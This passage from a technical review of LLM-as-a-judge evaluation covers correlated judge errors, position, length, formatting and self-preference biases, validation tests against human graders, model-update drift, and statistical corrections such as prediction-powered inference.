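*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this to nine judges on about 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine amounted to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth about 2.5 independent votes.

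A jury can still outperform every one of its members, as it did in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping. The jury combined 21 judge configurations, which provided about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and at 0.34 between families. By the formula, three judges from different families would provide 1.8 effective votes, most of what all 21 configurations provided.

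In PRIMEAPE, a jury did not beat the best single judge, which scored 49.4 on macro-F1. A majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, and a vote of all twelve scored 45.7. Choosing judges from different model families made little difference, since judges from the same family agreed about as well as others did (a kappa of 0.30 against 0.29). Rao and Callison-Burch took the median of their judges' scores and never found it significantly better than the most accurate judge. The formula ignores differences in ability, so adding weak judges to a strong one can make the result worse. A jury is worth testing when several judges are about equally good, but even a unanimous vote is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

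### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

Reading a judge's explanations may not reveal its errors, because an explanation can be a coherent argument for a wrong verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues gave annotators a judge's written reasons, without the instruction or the responses, and asked which verdict each reason supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the annotators inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the reasons and the correct one from 2%.

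The same pattern appeared when a language model checked the reasons, and it persisted after the researchers masked phrases that stated the preference openly. The one difference was that the reasons for wrong verdicts covered less of what the human annotators had written, with an average score of 21 to 23 out of 100, compared with 36 to 39 for correct verdicts. But a developer can see this difference only by collecting human reasons for the same texts.

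Chehbouni and colleagues describe plausible explanations as evidence of *face validity*, which means only that a measurement looks reasonable. They note that studies of judges' explanations mostly assess whether the explanations are coherent, and seldom whether they reflect how the model reached its verdict. Reading explanations can still help to find a misunderstood definition, as with Haiku's objection to financial advice, but it can't replace comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels.

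### When more than one answer is defensible

Human labellers can disagree because they are careless, because a definition is vague, or because the text allows two answers. More training may fix carelessness and a better definition may fix vagueness, but neither removes disagreement when the text allows two answers.

How several human scores are combined into one label can change a judge's measured error. In the essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 46.8% of the average scores fell halfway between two levels, and they rounded these up. Measured against the resulting labels, the Decider scored the essays 0.46 levels too low on average. If they had rounded down, its average error would have been almost exactly zero.

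Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied what happens when graders must pick one answer although they consider several reasonable. They call this *forced choice*. The alternative is a *response set*, in which graders mark every answer that they find reasonable. Their model connects the two:

O = F(Eθ).

The vector θ gives the share of people who would, on careful reflection, accept each set of answers. E adds errors of attention, F describes how people choose when they accept more than one answer, and O is the distribution of labels the researcher sees.

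Suppose 40 of 100 people think a comment is clearly not toxic, and the other 60 think either answer is reasonable. If those 60 all choose "not toxic" when they must pick one, all 100 labels will be "not toxic". But a website that wants to hide anything most people think could reasonably be called toxic should hide this comment. A judge that answers "toxic" would give the website the answer it needs, but would be marked wrong when validated against the labels.

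Because people and models can resolve ambiguous texts differently, the judge with the highest agreement may be the wrong one to deploy. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge selected by common validation methods performed up to 34% worse than the one selected when they accounted for multiple reasonable answers. The difference will depend on how many texts are ambiguous. For a criterion that often allows two answers, a developer can collect response sets for at least part of the sample, or add a "maybe" option with a rule for when to use it.

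### Criteria that change as people grade

Validation starts with defining the criterion, but people often can't define it fully until they have seen some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, some as code and some as judge prompts. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these marks.

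The practitioners kept refining their criteria as they graded, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Some criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them in advance. The study was small and used one task, but the problem seems likely in any new application.

Criteria drift can make a good judge look bad, because the early labels follow one definition and the later ones another. A pilot round helps prevent this. People grade a few dozen texts, discuss the difficult ones and revise the definition, then label a fresh sample with the definition fixed. If the definition changes again, they have to revisit the earlier labels. If the judge's prompt changes too, they also need a new held-out set to test the judge.

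EvalGen ends with a report card for each criterion, which shows how often a check agrees with the user. Two rates summarise the whole set of checks. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that they reject. If a user dislikes 10 of 40 outputs and the checks reject 8 of these and 3 of the others, coverage is 80% and the false failure rate is 10%. These rates are more useful than a single accuracy figure because accepting a bad output and rejecting a good one are rarely equally serious. However, EvalGen's users gave one mark to the whole output, so a bad mark didn't show which criterion the output had failed, and validating each criterion separately requires a label for each one.

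### Can the judge replace a human grader?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed comparing the judge with individual graders. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 texts.

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each text, measure how close that person's label is to the labels of the others, and how close the judge's label is.
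3. Compute how often the judge is at least as close as the person (p_judge), and how often the person is at least as close as the judge (p_person). Ties count for both.
4. Test whether p_judge > p_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge.
5. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

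Suppose three people score a summary 3, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it a 4. When the first person is left out, the judge matches the other two exactly and that person is a point away, so the judge does better. When the second person is left out, the judge and that person gave the same score, so they tie, and the tie counts in favour of both.

Calderon and colleagues let a judge pass while doing somewhat worse than a person. They set this allowance, ε, at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. If the judge is at least as close on 75% of texts and the expert on 90%, the difference of 0.15 is within the 0.2 allowed for experts but exceeds the 0.1 allowed for crowd workers. A judge can still fail because the sample is too small. With 100 texts, a difference of 0.15 wouldn't be statistically distinguishable from 0.2, so this judge would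 fail.

On SummEval as a whole, none of the six models passed with a plain prompt. When the researchers separated the criteria, most models passed on coherence and relevance and failed on fluency and consistency. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on the whole dataset. The models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

Like raw accuracy, the test can mislead when labels are imbalanced. On SummEval, Mistral-7B had a higher average p_judge than GPT-4o (0.62 against 0.48), even though its scores correlated far less with people's (0.12 against 0.54). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the imbalanced labels, which favour a judge that often answers 5. Neither model passed the test, but the example is a reason to report a rank correlation or kappa as well.

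### A test for different graders on each text

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the many datasets that have several labels per text but no fixed group of graders. The test draws a random sample of texts, takes three human labels for each and computes Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and computes alpha again. It repeats this many times, and the judge passes if the swap lowers alpha by no more than a set allowance in at least 95% of the repetitions. The default allowance is a tenth of the gap between the human alpha and 1, so if people have an alpha of 0.60, the judge may lower it to 0.56.

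Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a prompt that asked for reasoning first, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompting methods for each case. The second figure is somewhat generous because the best method was chosen on the same data. Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. On SummEval, replacing one expert with Gemini-3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65.

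One of the five methods was GEPA, the evolutionary prompt optimiser. Omar and colleagues tried it on small open-weight models, and judges with a GEPA prompt passed in 18.8% of cases, compared with 19.8% for those with the prompt that asked for reasoning. A pass-or-fail result can hide a modest improvement, but optimisation didn't make more of these judges good enough to replace a person.

One dataset of pictures had correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

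The test is unreliable when human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once human agreement (alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. At least five of their 20 datasets are below that threshold. Gemini passed on 16 of the 20, so at least one of its passes came from a dataset with too little human agreement for the result to mean much.

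### Two positions on model-based grading

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges prematurely. They question four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, that they evaluate capably, that they make larger evaluations possible, and that they are cost-effective even after counting social and environmental harm. Their most serious objection is that many of the human scores used to validate judges were collected with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.

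Their position paper has no new experiments. It is based on commonly cited work, much of which tested models that are now several years old, but its argument about labels doesn't depend on the age of the models. They expect model-based grading to be valuable if researchers address these problems.

The case for LLM judges rests on comparisons with individual human raters. GPT-4 agreed with voters on MT-Bench slightly more often than the voters agreed with one another. Calderon and colleagues found that at least one model passed their test on nine of ten datasets with some prompt. Newer results from Omar and colleagues are strong for the best models. Critics who demand near-perfect agreement hold judges to a standard that people don't meet.

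But these comparisons depend on who the people are. In SummEval, the crowd workers' scores had almost no correlation with the experts', so a judge that matched a typical crowd worker could be useless by the experts' standard. A judge can pass these tests by fitting into a particular group of graders, even if that group didn't measure the right quality, which is the possibility Chehbouni and colleagues raise.

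Their objection is much weaker when a developer has written a clear definition, chosen qualified graders and found that they agree. A strong current model then has a fair chance of matching one of those graders, though every judge that Omar and colleagues tried failed on some tasks, including one where human agreement was 0.90.

A judge also needs to be more accurate to replace a group of graders than to match one of them. The average of three experts' scores is usually more accurate than any one expert's score, because their errors partly cancel. A developer who replaces the group with one judge loses this benefit.

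## Systematic biases of judges and how they are tested

An LLM judge can agree well with human labels and still favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as their position in the prompt, length, formatting or the model that wrote them. The usual way to test for such a bias is to change one of these features, keep the content the same and check whether the verdict changes.

### Why a steady bias is worse than random error

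Suppose each of a judge's scores equals the text's true quality plus a constant bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ. If the developer averages the scores of n texts, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n.

Grading more texts shrinks the second term but leaves the first as it was.

A judge's bias can reverse a ranking only if it affects some systems' scores more than others. Suppose system A's answers deserve 3.6 points on average and system B's deserve 3.5, but the judge adds 0.3 points for bullet points, which only B uses. Grading more texts then makes the wrong ranking more likely. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, A comes out ahead in 33% of evaluations with 10 texts per system, in 8% with 100 texts, and in almost none with 1,000.

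Position bias is easier to handle than biases related to length, style or authorship because the developer can randomise the order of the answers. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 20% of pairs, a system that deserves to win 60% of its comparisons will win 58% with random ordering, and the ranking stays the same. Randomising doesn't help with the other biases because an answer's length, style and authorship are the same in either position.

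### Position

Developers test for position bias by having the judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Mikhailov and colleagues did this for the twelve judges in PRIMEAPE. Their position score is the share of verdicts for the answer shown first minus the share for the answer shown second, so a score of 0 means the judge favours neither position overall.

| Judge | Position score | Verdicts unchanged by the swap |
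|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +0.19 | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve | +0.14 | 64.8% |

Qwen3-32B favoured neither position by much, yet swapping the order of the two answers changed nearly a third of its verdicts. Its errors mostly cancel out over many pairs, but any single verdict is unreliable. A developer therefore needs to know both how strongly a judge favours one position and how often swapping the answers changes its verdict.

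Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges, with scores of at most 0.04. The test used pairs of identical answers, for which the right verdict is obviously a tie. A judge can pass it and still favour the first answer when the two differ. LLaMA-3.3-70B was in both studies and scored +0.19 on the real pairs in PRIMEAPE, so Soumik's test probably misses much of the bias.

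The standard remedy for position bias is to keep a verdict only if both orders produce it, and otherwise to record a tie. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points for the judges in Soumik's study. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, it lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of the loss comes from the scoring, because one answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better and a tie therefore always counts as wrong. With a single call, a judge whose verdict depends on the order would be right half the time. When the data contain no real ties, the developer could have a stronger judge or a person settle disagreements between the two orders. When the aim is only to rank systems, counting each disagreement as half a win for each system works well.

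### The order of the score options

A judge that grades one text at a time can favour a score because of its place in the list of options. Xu and colleagues tested this by rotating the descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5, so that each score appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would then choose each place 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B leaned the other way, choosing the last place 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, so no fixed order can suit every judge. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

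Xu and colleagues also had the judges rank four candidate answers to each prompt. Averaging over ten rotated lists instead of using the usual list ten times changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias can't fully explain this, because the top choice of the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. With output randomness set to zero, a judge gives nearly the same whole-number score each time it sees the usual list, which probably leaves many candidates tied. Averaging over different lists gives fractional scores that break those ties.

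Telling the judge to ignore the order left the position effect at 99% of its original size. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 92%, and adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced it to 66%. Averaging over several orders improved agreement with people more reliably than repeating one order. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten did, and five gave 87%. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones. The order of the criteria in a joint prompt is a separate source of bias and has to be corrected separately.

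### Length

LLM judges often prefer longer answers, but so do people, sometimes because longer answers contain more. A test that counts every preference above 50% as bias will therefore overstate the judges' bias. In PRIMEAPE, judges preferred the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people did in 60.2%, so the judges' excess was 4.7 percentage points, rather than the 14.9 measured from 50%. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer response about equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did.

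Even this comparison can't isolate length, because longer responses also differ in content. Soumik tried to separate length from content with 50 pairs in which a model had expanded an answer to nearly three times its length without adding facts. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for markdown |
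|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik assumed that a fair judge would call these pairs ties, but didn't check whether people would. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. An instruction to prefer short answers would be a poor remedy, since it could make a judge overlook missing content and would strengthen Claude's existing preference for shorter answers. None of Soumik's strategies reduced the preference for length in every judge. A developer can at least report results for pairs of similar length separately from those for pairs of very different length.

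### Style

The last column of the table comes from pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Soumik varied which version came first, so position doesn't explain the preference.

Formatting can make a text easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik therefore had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. With so few pairs, the human figure could be off by about 18 points either way. The 40-point gap between the people and the most biased judge is too large to be chance, but the 16-point gap for the least biased of the four might be.

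Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the markdown preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik also recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging. This seems better when formatting isn't one of the criteria, because it removes differences in formatting instead of relying on the judge to ignore them. If readers will see the formatting, the developer can grade it as a separate criterion.

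### Warnings and second looks

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two remedies on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. One was a warning in the judge prompt that described the bias. The other was a second pass, in which the judge checked its first verdict for the bias and decided again. The table averages the results over the three judges. The position row gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped, and the other rows give the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

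| Bias tested | Plain prompt | With a warning | With a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Assertive tone | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Position | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

The warning helped most against invented citations, such as a made-up university study in support of a false answer. The second pass helped less there because the judge often recognised the citation was fake but still concluded that its own judgement hadn't been biased. The warning did nothing useful against length and formatting biases. The second pass raised Gemma's accuracy on the length test from 76.4% to 91.6%, but it requires extra calls for every verdict.

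The gains on citations, tone and formatting may be overstated. In those three tests, the wrong answer always had the attractive feature, so a judge could score 100% on the citation test by rejecting every answer with a citation. Such a judge would be useless for grading research summaries. A fair test would also include correct answers with genuine citations and wrong answers without any.

Formatting swayed judges much less in this test than in Soumik's. The tests used different judges, but Yin and colleagues also paired a right answer with a wrong one, whereas Soumik's answers were equally good. Formatting may therefore matter most when two answers are close in quality, as they often are when a developer compares two versions of the same system.

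### Self-preference

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure *self-preference*, because a strong model's answers may actually be better. Researchers have tried several ways to remove this confound.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared each judge's preference for responses from its own model family with the preferences of annotators and unrelated judges. Nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed an excess preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points, the largest being GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's responses. However, family membership predicted this preference poorly. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own.

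Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of similar quality. Two outside judges scored answers by 20 models to 100 prompts, and answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against an equal one, in both orders. The measure is

β = ρ − ρ₀,

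where ρ is how often the model chose its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, for a β of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite tendency, with a β of −0.229. In total, eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Being a capable judge didn't make a model a fair one: LongCat had the strongest bias, yet it picked the better answer in 87% of clear-cut pairs.

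Subtracting the baseline can't remove general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues write that it does. Each of the two outside answers in a pair takes a turn as the designated one, so ρ₀ is half the share of pairs on which the model gave a consistent verdict. Subtracting it therefore corrects only for how decisive the model is. If a model picks answers with bullet points more often and also uses them in its own answers, β will be positive even if the model has no tendency to favour its own text as such. A negative β could likewise mean that the outside judges overrated the model's answers.

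Another method holds the answer fixed and changes the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes the average rank that other judges give a model's answer and subtracts the rank that the model gives it. If three outside judges rank an answer second, third and third, and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is 2.67 − 1 = 1.67 places. The answer's quality cancels out, though a shared style can still influence the result.

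Guessing on hard questions can also look like self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, and will then choose its own wrong answer about half the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge accepts both equally often, it shows poor judgement but no self-preference.

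Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% of being the better answer, which was 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so some self-preference remained. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers an average of 30.6%, which was 5.1 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so its apparent self-preference vanished. Self-preference is therefore real in some judges, but many of the older estimates are far too high.

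A judge that shares a system's preferences will favour that system in a ranking, whether or not it recognises its own text. Developers should therefore avoid using a judge to rank systems from its own family, and should compare the rankings from several unrelated judges. Asking a judge to reason step by step isn't a reliable remedy, since it reduced self-preference in some of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested and increased it in others.

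Yang and colleagues had more success with a prompt that makes the judge choose a winner on each of five criteria, with a majority vote deciding the overall winner. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less on average.

### Different biases on different criteria

PRIMEAPE measured all three biases on the same responses and criteria, and each one was strongest on a different criterion.

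| Bias | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Position score | Relevance (+0.20) | Naturalness (+0.06) |
| Excess preference for length | Naturalness (+6.5 points) | Relevance (+1.4 points) |
| Self-preference | Overall quality (+5.7 points) | Safety (+1.7 points) |

Self-preference was almost as strong on naturalness. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that naturalness and overall quality are their most subjective criteria. The judges may look fairer on safety than they are, because most responses were equally safe and gave them little reason to favour either one. A developer who tests only the overall verdict would miss most of the length bias on naturalness if naturalness has a small weight. That bias would matter a great deal to someone who uses the naturalness scores to choose a writing style.

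### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published a method for auditing judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- Score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using measures that correct for chance agreement.
- Use separate evaluators for separate criteria, and run at least two models on the same output.

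A judge could meet all of these sensible recommendations and still have a strong bias. A judge that always prefers markdown is stable, and a second model may well share the preference, as four of Soumik's five judges did. Agreement with experts reveals the bias only if the sample contains enough cases where the better answer has plainer formatting. The audit therefore needs tests that change the suspect feature directly.

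### Why a bias can survive prompt tuning

An optimiser that maximises agreement with human labels penalises a bias only if the bias lowers agreement on its training examples. If those examples are all plain prose, a judge's preference for markdown doesn't lower agreement. The bias appears only later, when a new version of the chatbot being graded starts using bullet points.

Tuning can strengthen a bias. In PRIMEAPE, annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgements on every criterion except safety. If an optimiser always showed response A first, it could raise agreement with the annotators by making the judge favour the first response. The same would happen with length if the longer answer was usually better in the training set.

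Without using an optimiser, Soumik raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% with a prompt that combined a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, run with the answers in both orders. Claude's preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. That rise is small and may be noise, but the large gain in agreement clearly didn't come from removing the style bias.

Some biases, such as a preference for scores at certain positions in the list, persist when the prompt is reworded. The developer then has to change the grading procedure, for example by averaging the judge's results over several orderings of the list.

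### Adding bias tests to the tuning

Many bias tests need no new human labels. Swapping two answers or removing their formatting leaves the content unchanged, so the judge should prefer the same answer as before, and developers can check this without knowing which answer is better. For a judge that scores single texts, they can compare its scores for the same text with and without formatting. Testing with padded answers is harder because people have to confirm that the extra words add nothing.

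One option is to subtract a penalty from the score that the optimiser maximises:

S(p) = a(p) − λ b(p),

where a(p) is the prompt's agreement with people, b(p) is the share of verdicts that change when they shouldn't, and λ sets the price of bias. Say one prompt has an agreement of 0.62 and changes 30% of its verdicts, while another has 0.60 and changes 10%. With λ at 0.2, they score 0.56 and 0.58, so the second wins. With λ at 0.05, the first wins. The drawback is that a big enough gain in agreement can pay for any amount of bias.

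A validation gate avoids this by setting a limit for each bias. It accepts a new prompt p′ in place of p only if

a(p′) ≥ a(p) and bₖ(p′) ≤ Lₖ for every bias k,

where Lₖ is the highest acceptable rate for bias k. For a judge with several criteria, the developer would apply the limits to each criterion separately. To test position and style together, the software can show each pair in both orders, first with markdown in one answer only and then in the other only. With 100 pairs, this takes 400 calls per candidate prompt. A measured rate of 20% then has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the limit needs some slack. To save calls, the software can run the bias tests only on prompts that have already passed the agreement test.

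The tests can also improve the rewrites. If the critic is told that a verdict changed when the bullet points were removed, it can propose a rule about formatting, which it couldn't infer from the human label alone.

A judge that calls every pair a tie passes all these tests, so the gate also needs pairs on which the verdict should change, such as a complete answer and a truncated one. The developer should also keep some kinds of edit for the final test, because a prompt tuned to ignore bullet points may still favour tables. Neither Soumik nor Yin and colleagues ran an optimiser, so it's unclear how much agreement a developer would have to give up to meet such limits.

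### When the judge model changes

A tuned prompt can stop working as intended when the provider updates the underlying model. Sunkavalli's essay-grading audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, whose total scores run from 0 to 1,000.

| Change of model | Change in the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
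| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce, and their direction varied even within the Sonnet family. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two cohorts would have seen scores drop by 133 points even if both cohorts wrote equally well. The models ran on a hosted platform, so the changes could come from the surrounding software as well as the models themselves, but the effect on the school would be the same either way.

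Tracking agreement with people can miss such changes. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases, but not when Llama's average score fell by 71 points. A more direct check is to rescore a fixed set of essays with each new version. In simulations based on the audit's data, rescoring 20 essays detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

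If 100 of the essays also have human scores, the developer can estimate each version's average error and subtract it. In simulations, this reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average, with an error of up to about 13 points in 95% of cases. But subtracting a constant doesn't correct a preference for markdown or for the first answer, so the developer also has to repeat the bias tests after an update.

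Where possible, the developer should request a specific dated version of the model rather than a name that the provider can later point to a different one. This only delays the problem, because providers also withdraw old versions. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

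## What can be concluded or built from an imperfect judge's scores

An LLM judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the developer knows how often it makes them. Estimating what share of a chatbot's responses are good requires the least from the judge, because a modest number of human labels can correct the estimate. Ranking several chatbots is harder, since the judge may misgrade one more often than another. Training or tuning a model on the scores requires the most from the judge, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

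### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a chatbot's responses. Human labels show that it passes 90% of good responses (its *sensitivity*) and fails 70% of bad ones (its *specificity*). If θ is the true share of good responses, then

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the good responses that the judge passes, and the second is the bad ones that it passes by mistake. Solving for θ gives

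θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here θ is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. If 50 of 100 responses are good, the judge passes 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, which matches the observed pass rate of 60%.

The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from research on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that whether the raw pass rate is too high or too low depends on the system being graded. With the error rates above, it is too high when fewer than 75% of the system's responses are good and too low when more than 75% are.

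The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad responses equally often. It is also the factor by which the judge shrinks differences, so with a J of 0.6, a true improvement of 10 points appears as 6. Dividing the measured difference by J corrects for this but also magnifies the noise.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates only roughly can still compute a range for the true rate. If the specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75, an observed rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate between 45% and 54%. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's outputs as the truth or apply rough corrections that don't model its errors.

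### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative also works for scores on a scale. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average on many texts and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a labelled sample:

estimate = mean judge score on the unlabelled texts + mean (human score − judge score) on the labelled texts.

Suppose the judge gives 2,000 summaries an average score of 3.9 out of 5. On another 100 summaries, drawn at random from the same source, people give an average of 3.4 and the judge gives 3.8. The judge's average on those 100 is 0.4 too high, so subtracting 0.4 from 3.9 gives an estimate of 3.5 for the average score people would give.

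The benefit depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the 100 human labels alone give a 95% margin of error of 0.20. With a correlation of 0.82 between judge and people, prediction-powered inference reduces the margin to 0.13. With a correlation of 0.5, it brings no improvement, because the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores vary as much as the human scores do.

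A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = mean human score + λ × (mean judge score on the unlabelled texts − mean judge score on the labelled texts).

The software estimates the best weight for the judge's scores, λ, from the labelled sample. If the judge is useless, λ is near 0 and the estimate is close to the average of the human labels. When judge scores are plentiful, the best λ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, calculated from the scores themselves rather than their ranks. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 25%.

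By this standard, even successful prompt tuning can have little value. In Darshan and Divekar's experiment on SummEval, DeepSeek v4's best joint prompt had an average Spearman correlation of 0.43. If its Pearson correlation was similar, it would save about 18% of the labels, compared with 15% for the untuned prompt. Preferences between chatbots aren't much easier to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If people chose each side equally often and the judge's errors were symmetrical, the correlation would be 0.37 and the saving about 13%.

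In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches for yes/no grades and proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, with 1,000 responses graded only by the judge and another 200 labelled by people, half of them good.

| Method | Centre of the estimate | 95% margin of error |
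|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 60% | 3.0 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | 6.9 points |
| Correction by error rates | 50% | 10.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | 6.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 50% | 5.7 points |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest interval, but it is the only estimate whose interval doesn't contain the true value. The error-rate correction does worse than using the labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and makes no use of how many labelled responses were good. With a more accurate judge, the correction can do better than the labels alone.

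### What the corrections assume

The error-rate correction has an advantage when the labelled texts contain a different mix of good and bad responses from the new ones. Suppose the labels in the example come from an earlier month, when 80% of responses were good. The judge would have passed 78% of those, so prediction-powered inference would add 2 points to the judge's 60% pass rate on the new responses and report 62%. The error-rate correction would still give 50% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

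That condition can also fail, for example if a new version of the chatbot makes subtler mistakes, which lowers the judge's specificity. Using a fresh random sample of the responses being graded protects both methods against this.

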